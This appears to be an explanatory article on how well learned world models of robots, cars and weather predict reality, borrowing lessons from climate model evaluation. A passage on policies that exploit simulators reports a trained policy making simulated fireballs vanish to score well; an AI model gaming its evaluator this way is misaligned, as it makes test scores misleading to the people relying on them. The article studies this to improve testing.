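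The three studies that the IPCC averaged were not independent because they used many of the same models and the same recent temperatures. Gyuleva and colleagues later found an error that probably affected much of this work. They trained a statistical model to estimate, from maps of surface temperature, how much natural variability had raised or lowered the global average each year. Natural variability had slowed the warming from 1981 to 2014, the period that some influential earlier studies used. Gyuleva and colleagues estimate that constraints based on data ending in 2014 put the transient climate response about 0.3°C too low, and that natural variability accounts for about 0.2°C of this.

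They also calculated a constraint from satellite measurements of the energy imbalance, which gave much higher values than surface temperature did.

| Evidence | Best estimate of transient response | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment, 2021 | 1.8°C | 1.2–2.4°C |
| Surface temperature, 1981–2024, unadjusted | 1.7°C | 1.2–2.2°C |
| Energy imbalance, 2001–2024, unadjusted | 2.4°C | 1.8–3.0°C |
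| Gyuleva and colleagues' revised range | 2.25°C | 1.9–2.6°C |

Removing natural variability did not fully resolve the conflict. No model reproduced both the temperature trend since 1981 and the energy trends since 2001, so the models may share an error, or the climate may have begun to respond differently. When the researchers used trends since 2001 for both temperature and energy, one family of models matched them. Gyuleva and colleagues caution that constraints from these shorter periods are much more uncertain.

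The study that Aris (2026) describes in *The world is on track to warm 25% more* gives a revised range that ends at 2.6°C, so it still excludes the hottest models, and it now excludes the coolest ones too. This supports a more modest conclusion than Aris's claim that the models scientists discarded were right. Aris quotes the climate scientist Drew Shindell, who welcomes the removal of natural variability but isn't yet convinced that the energy trends are a good basis for judging models.

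In his update in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, Hausfather finds that the CMIP6 average has warmed about 25% faster than the real world over the past 55 years, but that these models fit the last two decades better than earlier generations do. He thinks it is probably too early to tell whether the recent acceleration in warming will last.

Scientists still screen models using criteria from the 2021 assessment. RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, compares observations with all the CMIP6 models and with a subset whose transient response is between 1.4 and 2.2°C. If the revised range is right, that subset excludes some plausible models and includes some whose response is too low.

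### What a learned simulator can borrow

Oreskes and colleagues remarked in passing that their argument probably also applies to artificial intelligence models. Not all of the practices climate scientists developed in response apply to a learned simulator of an AI system's surroundings.

Comparing old projections with later events is probably the most useful of these practices to copy. A company can record its simulator's predictions before it releases a robot and score them afterward. It can also separate the simulator's errors from wrong assumptions about conditions, as Hausfather and colleagues did with forcing. If the simulator predicted failures on 4% of trips and the robots fail on 6%, the engineers can rerun it with the mix of crowded and quiet corridors the robots actually met. If it now gives 6%, the main mistake was in the expected mix. If it still gives 4%, the simulator is wrong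 about what happens in those corridors.

The hot models are also a reason to test the particular response that a prediction depends on. A world model may have excellent average scores but mispredict how people react when a robot approaches quickly, and that reaction could determine the failure rate.

Emergent constraints would be harder to borrow. A company could train twenty simulators and find that those with longer stopping distances also predict more collisions, then measure the real stopping distance. That connection has an obvious physical explanation. But for a simulator of customers talking to a chatbot, there may be no theory to distinguish a real connection from a coincidence.

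The lack of theory matters most when conditions change. Climate scientists can learn from an ice age because the physics was the same then. The laws of motion won't change either, so the makers of a robot simulator can at least check whether generated objects obey them. But no such laws describe how people will treat a new kind of chatbot, and using it may change their behavior.

Developers of learned models can check many of their predictions within weeks, whereas climate scientists have only one Earth and had to wait decades to score 17 projections. A company with a thousand robots could score hundreds of predictions in a month, and could also randomly assign policies to the robots to see which works better. Some of this advantage disappears when the company replaces the policy or retrains the simulator, and predictions about rare accidents still take longer to check.

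Early results can also mislead, as the temperatures of 1981–2014 did. If a robot's true failure rate is 4% per trip, it will fail at most once in its first 100 independent trips about 9% of the time. A company that discarded the simulators predicting more failures after such a lucky start would make much the same mistake.

Agreement between learned simulators deserves less weight than agreement between climate models. Climate modeling centers share theories and some code, but they also make many separate choices about how to represent clouds or oceans, whereas world models trained on the same video share its gaps. If the errors of any two of *n* equally accurate simulators have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

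*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten simulators provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above two. Developers can estimate the correlation from past cases, as climate scientists have done, but only for situations where they know what happened. If none of the training videos shows a bed rolling into a glass door, all ten simulators may get that collision wrong in the same way. A conventional physics simulation, or a staged collision with a real door, would be a better check than an eleventh simulator trained on the same videos.

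## What happens when a simulator is asked about conditions it was not trained on?

A world model whose training videos never show a bed hitting a glass door will still generate images of that collision if a robot causes one, and they may look as convincing as its other images. The collision lies outside the model's training envelope, the range of conditions and actions that its training data cover. A low average error on ordinary cases is little evidence that such a prediction is accurate. A model with a low average error can also have errors that build up over a long rollout, gaps in its training data caused by how earlier agents behaved, and faults that a policy learns to exploit.

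### How small errors build up

Suppose that, from any given state and action, a simulator's next step departs from reality with probability at most *d*. If the simulator and the real system start out identical, they are still identical after *H* steps with probability at least (1 − *d*)^*H*. The simulated probability of any outcome, such as a collision within those steps, can therefore be wrong by at most:

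1 − (1 − *d*)^*H*

With *d* = 0.01 and *H* = 50, this limit is about 0.39, so a simulator that is 99% reliable at each step could estimate the chance of a collision at 5% when it is really 44%.

In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, a result of this kind is called the simulation lemma. It usually limits the error in an agent's predicted total reward. If the agent can earn up to one point after each of 50 steps, a one-step error of 1% could make the predicted total wrong by up to about 10.9 points. When *d* is small, this limit grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because an early departure can affect every later reward.

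The lemma assumes that the simulator starts from the true state, and that this state includes everything that affects what happens next. Most importantly, the limit on *d* must hold in every state the tested policy reaches. Developers usually measure the error on recordings of earlier policies, which may have reached different states.

Suppose the hospital company's simulator is wrong on 0.1% of steps in open corridors and 20% of steps beside glass walls. If only 1% of the recorded steps were beside glass, the average error is about 0.3%. Multiplying that by 50 steps gives a limit of about 15% on the error in any probability. But if a new policy spends half its time beside glass, the average error is about 10%, and the same multiplication gives 500%. That limit is useless, because a probability can't be off by more than 100%.

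The lemma describes the worst case, and real errors can also shrink. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 cm to a robot's predicted position. If existing errors also grow by 10% per step, the total after 50 steps is about 11.6 meters. If the policy instead keeps steering toward the middle of the corridor, so that existing errors shrink by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 10 cm.

Long rollouts, like climate projections, can still be useful for averages after they stop matching particular events. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) reports that three versions of ACE, a neural climate model, remained stable for at least four decades, or more than 58,000 six-hour steps. Stability alone doesn't show that their averages were right.

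### Observed and imposed actions

A driving world model learns from trips on which a human or an earlier policy chose the actions. It is reliable only for the combinations of situation and action that occurred on those trips. If careful drivers never turned sharply on wet roads, their recordings don't show when a car would skid. A new policy may choose other actions, and the simulator then has to extrapolate. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap and treat it as a case of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one policy would do using data that another policy collected.

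A world model can be wrong even about actions that appear often in its data, because agents choose those actions for a reason. Suppose human operators drove the hospital's robots by remote control and slowed down at blind corners when they heard footsteps. The world model learns from the robots' cameras, which recorded no sound. In 1,000 approaches to a corner, someone was behind it 100 times. The operators slowed down on 90 of those approaches, and on 110 of the other 900. When someone was there, slow robots had a near miss 20% of the time and fast robots 80%.

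The recordings therefore contain 18 near misses in 200 slow approaches and 8 in 800 fast ones. A policy that cannot hear footsteps and always drives at one speed would get very different results:

| Speed | Near misses in the recordings | Near misses if a policy imposes this speed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9% | 2% |
| Fast | 1% | 8% |

A model that learned the recorded pattern perfectly would make driving fast look nine times safer, when it is really four times more dangerous. In its rollouts, people would often appear from behind the corner because the robot had slowed down. More recordings of the same operators would only make the model more confident in this mistake. Statisticians call this confounding. The footsteps affected the operators' choice of speed and were also a sign of danger. Adding sound to the training data would solve the problem in this example, but developers often don't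 know what their operators were reacting to.

The same distinction matters for climate models, since people want to know what would happen if they changed the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Zhang notes that NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with neural networks, has no carbon dioxide input. Its users therefore can't change carbon dioxide directly. ACE2 takes carbon dioxide as an input, along with sea temperatures, sea ice and sunlight. But carbon dioxide and sea temperatures have risen together since 1979, so a network trained on the historical record may have trouble separating their effects.

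### Policies that exploit the simulator

Developers who train or choose a policy inside a simulator favor policies that score well there. Some score well because they are good, and others because the simulator overestimates them. Suppose 100 policies would all fail on 5% of real trips, and the simulator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5% on average, so the chosen policy will appear to fail half as often as it really does.

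Training can make this worse, because it changes the policy step by step in whatever direction raises the score. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained policies inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player tries to survive as long as possible. In early experiments, a policy learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing, and it could make fireballs disappear as they formed.

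Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the model's predictions were. At the lowest setting, the simulated monsters never fired, no matter what the player did. A policy trained at this setting survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. More randomness made the model harder to exploit. The best policy trained this way averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

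A search for rare events can also find a simulator's errors. *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (2026) describes a search for developing tropical cyclones (also called hurricanes or typhoons) that repeatedly continues the simulated runs that have reached lower and lower air pressures. The neural model also produced false areas of low pressure over uneven terrain, which the search could have counted as storms, so the researchers excluded some regions and checked that each remaining low had the structure of a cyclone.

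### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather records allow a more controlled test, because researchers can leave events out of the training data and then test the model on them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural weather model. They removed every moment between 1979 and 2015 when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, on a scale that ends at 5. For comparison, they made one complete training set and another that kept the strong storms but had the same number of moments removed at random. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

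The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the comparison networks on global weather and weaker storms. They also predicted the paths of strong storms well, but badly underestimated how strong those storms would become. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all forecasts from the comparison networks had its pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days, and nothing in these forecasts indicated that they were wrong.

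Sun and colleagues also removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data for only one ocean at a time, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These networks did predict that storms would intensify in the ocean with no strong ones in its training data, though less well than the network trained on all the data. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not make up for the missing cyclones, even though pressures in those storms can be just as low. Temperature contrasts between air masses drive storms outside the tropics, whereas tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapor.

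Forecasts of a real event gave similar evidence. In April 2024, 60 mm of rain fell on the area around Dubai in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIFS and another neural model, GraphCast, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

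The training data contained equally heavy rain from similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues think the models learned from these storms, a process they call translocation, and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. They supported this explanation by tracing which regions influenced the forecast and by training a model further on altered data. But retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, as they had done with FourCastNet, would have cost too much, so they did not do it, and the evidence for translocation is weaker here than for FourCastNet.

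*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) suggests that some extrapolation may be possible. The researchers left the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, out of the training data for a model called StormGen, and report that its generated storms agreed with the omitted ones. But they defined "extreme" by duration and peak intensity together, so the training data might still have included similar durations and similar intensities in separate storms. They also gave the model each storm's initial rainfall and told it to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster would not be told that the storm will be extreme.

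### Record heat

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three neural models with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based system. They counted 162,751 cases in 2020 in which the temperature at a place exceeded its 1979–2017 record for that month. Most of the neural models were more accurate than HRES on temperature overall, but HRES was more accurate on the records. The neural models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature exceeded the record, as if something limited how high their forecasts could go.

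In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair. Those neural models learn to minimize their average squared error, which pushes them to predict the mean of the possible outcomes. If 34°C and a record 40°C are equally likely, the forecast that minimizes this error is 37°C. HRES instead follows one possible course of the weather.

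Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are groups of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. In 2022, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For the neural ensemble WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9 to 17%. A simple statistical adjustment reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16%, but the adjusted ensemble predicted records too often.

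The result depended partly on which data the forecasts were checked against. WeatherNext 2 clearly did better when checked against ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, but the results were mixed with ERA5. It also did better at 5,778 weather stations, though it still missed about half the records.

These findings are compatible with a limit on extrapolation, because a temperature that breaks a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a model could predict it by translocation, applying what it learned from one place to another. Wessel and colleagues studied only heat in one year, and say that their results do not rule out problems beyond the training data. Their study also gives users of a simulator a reason to check whether its output is meant to be an average or one possible future, since a policy tested only in average weather would not be tested in storms.

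### A warmer world

A neural climate model has to simulate conditions that will eventually be new everywhere. In *CAMulator*, Chapman, Schreck and colleagues (2025) trained one on output from a physics-based atmosphere model. It reproduced that model's yearly climate and patterns such as El Niño. But when they gave it sea temperatures beyond those in training, its high latitudes were too cold, especially in the northern winter. They suspect this happened because its land and sea ice could not respond to the atmosphere.

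Researchers have looked for ways to test such models before the climate changes. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) describes tests of models trained on data from 1979–1988 and evaluated on data from 2019–2025, and concludes that the learned models are not robust. It also reports that training models on the cooler season and testing them on the warmer one was a useful stand-in for climate change where the warming signal was strong enough. The hospital company could similarly train a simulator on quiet shifts and test it on busy ones.

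*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tests a neural ocean model on the climate of about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different but average temperatures were fairly close to those in the training data. The model recovered complicated temperature changes in the top kilometer of some oceans. This result is encouraging, but a much warmer ocean would be a harder test.

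### Can a network learn how clouds work?

The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh thinks that failures in warmer conditions have a deeper cause. In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* (Kawamleh, 2021), she discusses a 2018 study in which Stephan Rasp and colleagues trained a network on a year of output from a detailed cloud model. They then used the network in a climate model in place of the usual simplified formulas. The combined model reproduced the average climate, approximately conserved energy, and ran stably when the researchers raised sea temperatures by up to 3°C. When they raised them by 4°C, the band of heavy rain near the equator became indistinct and large temperature errors appeared, particularly in the stratosphere.

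Kawamleh argues that the network had fitted its training data without learning the physical relationships behind them. A traditional formula represents cloud processes at least indirectly, so scientists can test its assumptions separately. For example, some formulas assumed that tall clouds form only when the air is unstable, and observations that conflicted with this assumption reduced confidence in models that used it. A network has no such assumption to check, so scientists can judge it mainly by how well it fits the data, but training is designed to produce a good fit whether or not the network will work in a warmer climate. She concludes that representing physical processes contributes to reliability in a way that nothing else can replace.

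Traditional formulas also depend on tuning, and are less grounded in physics than this contrast suggests. Jebeile, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning and the quest for objectivity in climate model parameterization*, note that some tuned values don't correspond to anything in the real atmosphere. These formulas may also fail in a new climate.

Networks can also reproduce physical relationships that nobody built into them. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. Its training scored wind and pressure separately at each place, so nothing directly rewarded it for getting their relationship right. Yet in its simulated cyclones, the strongest winds and lowest pressures had a rank correlation of −0.83, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's operational estimates. FGN also located storms better than ECMWF's physics-based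 ensemble in its predictions for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025, although its peak winds were too weak.

The best reply to Kawamleh is that the failure at 4°C may come from the form of the network's inputs. The amount of water vapor in the air rises as the climate warms and can exceed anything in the training data, but relative humidity stays within much the same range. Tom Beucler and colleagues reported in *Climate-invariant machine learning* (2024) that networks given inputs like relative humidity worked better in climates they had not been trained on. This answers the claim that learned cloud processes cannot generalize, but it partly supports Kawamleh, because scientists needed physical knowledge to choose the inputs.

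### What the remedies can catch

One remedy is to detect unfamiliar inputs. Oefinger and colleagues want each world model to come with a stated range of training conditions and to give no verdict outside it, though they say no general detection method yet exists for different kinds of robots. One candidate, conformal prediction, can set an alarm with a known rate of false alarms. That rate is guaranteed only if new cases come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the alarm, and a new policy can change that distribution.

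The storm studies show how hard it is to define "unfamiliar". An alarm set to sound when pressure fell below the lowest value anywhere in the training data would have missed Hurricane Lee, because the data still contained equally low pressures outside the tropics. An alarm that checked wind and humidity separately would have missed the Dubai storm, since neither was unprecedented there. The combination of the two, measured as the amount of moisture moving north, was new, but an alarm for that would have rejected two accurate forecasts. No such alarm would catch the mistake about the hospital's blind corners, where both speeds were familiar.

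Developers can also train several simulators and treat disagreement as a warning. But simulators with the same gap in their training data may make the same mistake. The five FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms all wrongly predicted that Lee would weaken. Zhang and colleagues also found that different neural weather models tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events. A policy trained to score well in several simulators is less able to exploit a fault in only one of them, but it can still exploit a fault they share.

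Physical constraints rule out some impossible predictions, such as a robot arm passing through a table, but many wrong predictions still satisfy them. CAMulator, for example, conserves air mass, moisture and energy, but still became too cold at high latitudes. A forecast that breaks a physical rule can also still be accurate in other ways. The winds near the center of FourCastNet's storms did not properly balance the pressure, even in the networks that predicted the storms' strength fairly well.

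More varied data can widen the range of conditions a model is trained on. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) suggests adding simulated extremes to the training data of weather models, though this would also pass on any errors in the simulation. The training data for WeatherNext Cyclones instead included a database of past storms. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, its forecasts of storms' paths, strength and size from 2023 to 2025 had an average advantage of at least a day over leading operational models, meaning a three-day forecast was about as accurate as a rival's two-day forecast. These storms were not necessarily stronger than those in training, so the result does not show that the model can extrapolate.

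Developers can learn what imposed actions do by choosing some actions at random. The hospital company could randomize its robots' speed at blind corners, with staff who know about the test playing the people around the corner. If the staff appeared as often as people did in the recordings, 500 approaches at each speed would produce about 10 near misses at the slow speed and 40 at the fast one. This would reveal the mistake in the original simulator even if nobody knew that the operators had listened for footsteps.

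Such trials provide evidence only about the actions and conditions they include, and some actions are too dangerous to try. A policy trained in the corrected simulator may also encounter a new fault. The company can run that policy on a few supervised trips, add the recordings to the training data, and train both the simulator and the policy again. Each round can correct faults the latest policy encountered, but a few trips may not reveal a rare fault.

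## Do tests in world models predict how robots and cars behave?

Developers could accept these faults if tests in a world model were still usually right. Robotics researchers have begun to check this by running the same policies in a world model and on a real robot. Their results mostly support using a world model to choose among policies, as long as the policies and scenes resemble those the model learned from. The results give much less reason to trust the simulated success rates.

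### How a test works

A test starts from a real image, such as a frame from a camera above a table with a carrot and a plate. The policy receives this frame and a written instruction ("put the carrot on the plate") and chooses a movement. The world model then generates what the camera would show next, and the policy uses that to choose its next movement. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, which together make up a rollout. A judge then decides whether the robot completed the task. A policy's simulated success rate is the share of its rollouts that the judge passes.

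*WorldGym* describes an early system of this kind. Its judge is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. According to *World-Gymnast* (2026), a rollout in WorldGym lasts up to 40 steps, and the judge assesses it five times and the majority verdict stands. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the judge receives only three frames, from the start, middle and end of the rollout. A robot that hit the plate against the wall between those frames could still pass.

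Judges also make mistakes. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an early version of the WorldGym paper, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge on recordings of real robots. GPT-4o recognized 81% of the successful runs and rarely marked a failed run as a success. If a judge missed 19% of successes and never marked a failure as a success, a policy that succeeded 60% of the time would appear to succeed about 49% of the time, even in a perfect world model.

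### Comparisons with real robots

*WorldGym* compares simulated and real success rates for three policies on 17 tasks, taking the real rates from earlier published tests. Paper Notes' summary of the paper gives the correlation between the two rates as 0.78, where 1 would mean that they fit a rising straight line exactly. According to the project page, the system is "a practical starting point" for testing before deployment, but realistic interactions between objects remain difficult to generate.

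*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged the videos. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The researchers ran more than 1,600 real trials across all their experiments.

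They also used an image editor to change the starting scenes, then built matching scenes in the real world. They added a colored cloth behind the objects, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would reduce performance the most, the cloth less, and the toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

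*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compares robot policies' scores in a learned world model with their scores on a real robot. It covers four kinds of policy at different stages of training and four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate, and sweeping small pieces into a tray. Each policy ran from 20 starting arrangements, both in the model and on the robot. The scores were strongly correlated on every task, though policies tended to score slightly higher in the model on all but the block task. The starting arrangements came from the range of conditions in the model's training data, so the comparison doesn't test whether the scores would also correlate in unfamiliar conditions.

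In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two policies on each of three tasks. They ran each of the six combinations 120 times in the world model and 120 times on the robot, starting each simulated rollout from the first images of a real one. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.97. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' scores in 4,188 simulated rollouts and their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-world results.

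Some papers report high correlations with a conventional simulator rather than with real-world results. *PrimeSim*, for example, reports a correlation of 0.99 with LIBERO. If success rates in LIBERO had a correlation of 0.7 with real ones, PrimeSim's correlation with real success rates could be anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.79.

### What a high correlation shows

A high correlation is weak evidence when few points lie behind it. To calculate a 95% confidence interval, statisticians first convert the correlation *r* into another quantity, *z*:

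*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

The standard error of *z* is about 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of independent points. For WoVR+, an *r* of 0.97 gives a *z* of 2.09, and six points give a standard error of 0.58. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *z*, from 0.96 to 3.22, which converts back to a correlation between 0.74 and 1.00.

The same calculation gives these intervals for the other comparisons:

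| Comparison | Points | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues, changed scenes | 4 | 0.86 | −0.58 to 1.00 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 6 | 0.97 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| *WorldGym* | 51 | 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.87 |

The first row assumes one point for each kind of change, and the last assumes that the correlation covers all 51 combinations of policy and task. The intervals for WoVR+ and WorldGym overlap, so these results don't establish that WoVR+ is the better simulator. More rollouts would make each point more precise but would not add points. Several points share a task or a policy, so they aren't fully independent, and the true uncertainty is probably greater.

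A correlation across tasks can also be high just because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose policy A succeeds on 22% of real attempts at a hard task, 52% at a moderate one and 82% at an easy one, and policy B does six percentage points better on each. A simulator that swapped the two policies' rates would rank the worse policy higher on all three tasks. The correlation between simulated and real success rates would still be 0.97, because the simulated rates would roughly reflect how hard each task is.

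WoVR+ did better than this imaginary simulator. Zhou and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94. If there were no ties, only one neighboring pair among the six results was in the wrong order. But the six results include only three comparisons between two policies on the same task, and the misplaced pair could be one of them.

Choromanski and colleagues also use a measure that is closer to a developer's choice between policies. For each policy, they find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest real difference in success rate. They then average these differences across policies. The score is zero if the simulator makes no ranking mistakes, and mistakes count for more when the policies' real success rates are further apart. Suppose three policies really succeed 50%, 52% and 80% of the time. A simulator that reversed the first two would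 score about 0.013, while one that reversed the last two would score about 0.19.

### When the policies are unfamiliar

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warned that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may be inaccurate for a new one. Quevedo and colleagues' results include an example from a world model trained partly on runs of a policy called OpenVLA in LIBERO. They compared success rates in the world model with those in LIBERO, both for OpenVLA itself and for copies whose movements they had disturbed with random noise.

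| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four sets of tasks | 67% | 42% |
| With a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the world model preserves rankings. It did correctly rank the three noisy copies, as well as the four sets of tasks by how well OpenVLA did on them. But in the world model, OpenVLA succeeded 42% of the time and its slightly noisy copy 50%, so a developer comparing the two would have chosen the copy, which almost always failed in LIBERO. The margins of error are wide enough that the two simulated rates might really be equal. Even then, the world model wouldn't help a developer choose between two policies whose success rates in LIBERO differ by 58 percentage points.

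The researchers suggest that the model tends to wrongly predict success when a policy's actions are unlike those in its training data. These figures come from an early version of the system and were compared with results from another simulator, so they don't measure how often this happens with current models and real robots. They are still evidence that agreement among similar policies is a poor guide to a very different one.

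### Success rates and failures

World models have erred in both directions when predicting success rates. The predicted rates were too low in Google DeepMind's comparison and slightly too high on three of the four tasks that Wang, Syed and colleagues tested. Quevedo and colleagues found both errors in one model. A developer can use a few real trials to correct an error that is the same for every policy, but if the error varies between policies, correcting it for a given policy requires real trials of that policy.

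The error can also change during a rollout. Zhou and colleagues had a robot pack a phone into a box, a task with four stages and about 700 steps. When the world model generated the whole task, it increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages, and in one replay objects drifted or disappeared. The estimates were more accurate when the researchers started each stage from recorded images. Eight-second tests like Google DeepMind's would not reveal this problem.

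Real trials can check a predicted success rate only roughly, because their results vary by chance. If a policy succeeds half the time, 20 real trials measure its success rate to within about 22 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 120 trials measure it to within about 9.

Choromanski and colleagues also used their simulator to find failures, which doesn't require accurate rates. They generated scenes with hazards and looked for unsafe behavior. In one rollout, the policy was given the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" and moved the gripper into a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. They recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved as predicted. These two cases show that the simulator can find real faults, but not what share of the failures it predicts are real or how many hazards it misses.

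Training inside a world model gives another kind of evidence. Zhou and colleagues trained a policy in their world model, and its average success rate on six real-robot tasks rose from 39% to 56%. The simulated successes and failures must therefore have carried some information about real ones. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a simulator useful for ranking policies may be unsafe for training them, because a policy may learn to exploit it.

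### Why the usual order of trust is reversed

When a car crashes in a conventional simulator, engineers usually suspect the driving software, because they built the simulator from separate parts, such as sensors and vehicle physics, and checked those parts against measurements. Oefinger and colleagues argue that a learned simulator reverses this order of trust. A newly trained world model has had no such checks, and it generates events for which no recording exists. Engineers therefore have to test the model before they can use its results as evidence about the driving software.

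Oefinger and colleagues call the gap between such a model and reality immeasurable. This is too strong as a general claim, since the robot studies measured the gap for particular policies and tasks. The claim is more plausible for single events, because no recording could show whether a generated pedestrian would have stepped back from the curb.

The problem is also less severe for simulators that rebuild a scene from a recorded drive, because engineers can compare the rebuilt scene with the recording. Giving the learned model less to do can also reduce the problem. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes a driving system called OmniDreams that generates only the sensor images, while a conventional simulator handles the traffic and physics.

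For fully generated worlds, Oefinger and colleagues arrange their five levels of evidence in an "admissibility ladder", which they adapted from standards for conventional simulators and vehicle safety. A world model must meet each level's requirements before it can reach the next.

| Level | What the developer can claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks plausible, which supports no claim about the policy | Measures of visual quality and consistency over time |
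| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures | Rollouts that vary systematically with the commanded action |
| L2: envelope-declared | Results are valid within stated conditions and up to a stated length of rollout | A declared training envelope, a limit on rollout length, checks against real behavior, and a way to detect and refuse unfamiliar inputs |
| L3: failure-attributable | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure | Data on real failures and a method for separating the two causes |
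| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, policies that do well in simulation do well in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

A model can reach L1 without modeling the world accurately. A generated car that turns left and right on command responds to actions, but it may turn on ice as if the road were dry. Checks at L2 should catch this. At L3, results outside the training envelope still don't count as evidence, but engineers can at least tell when the simulator caused a failure.

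The robot studies started with the kind of evidence that L4 requires. On the ladder, however, a correlation counts only inside a declared envelope, and the noisy copies of OpenVLA show why. L4 also requires only a correlation, and as in the hospital example, a correlation can support a ranking of policies but not a failure rate. Oefinger and colleagues leave open whether the levels are in the right order and whether together they are enough.

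### Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues tried out the lower levels by comparing two driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Each generates a video of the road ahead as the car follows a commanded path. The researchers used 400 clips, 50 for each of eight maneuvers, such as turning, starting and stopping. A separate network then estimated the car's maneuver and path from each generated video.

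They measured visual quality mainly by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares statistical features of generated and real videos.

| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Followed the commanded maneuver (chance: 0.125) | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of rollouts ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 0.08 | 0.28 |
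| Longest rollout with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

A developer who chose by visual quality would pick Vista, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. Vista's lead in FVD was small, though it was larger, at 51.6 to 86.1, on a version of FVD that responds more to motion. Epona's lead in following maneuvers, 21 percentage points over 400 clips, is much too large to be chance.

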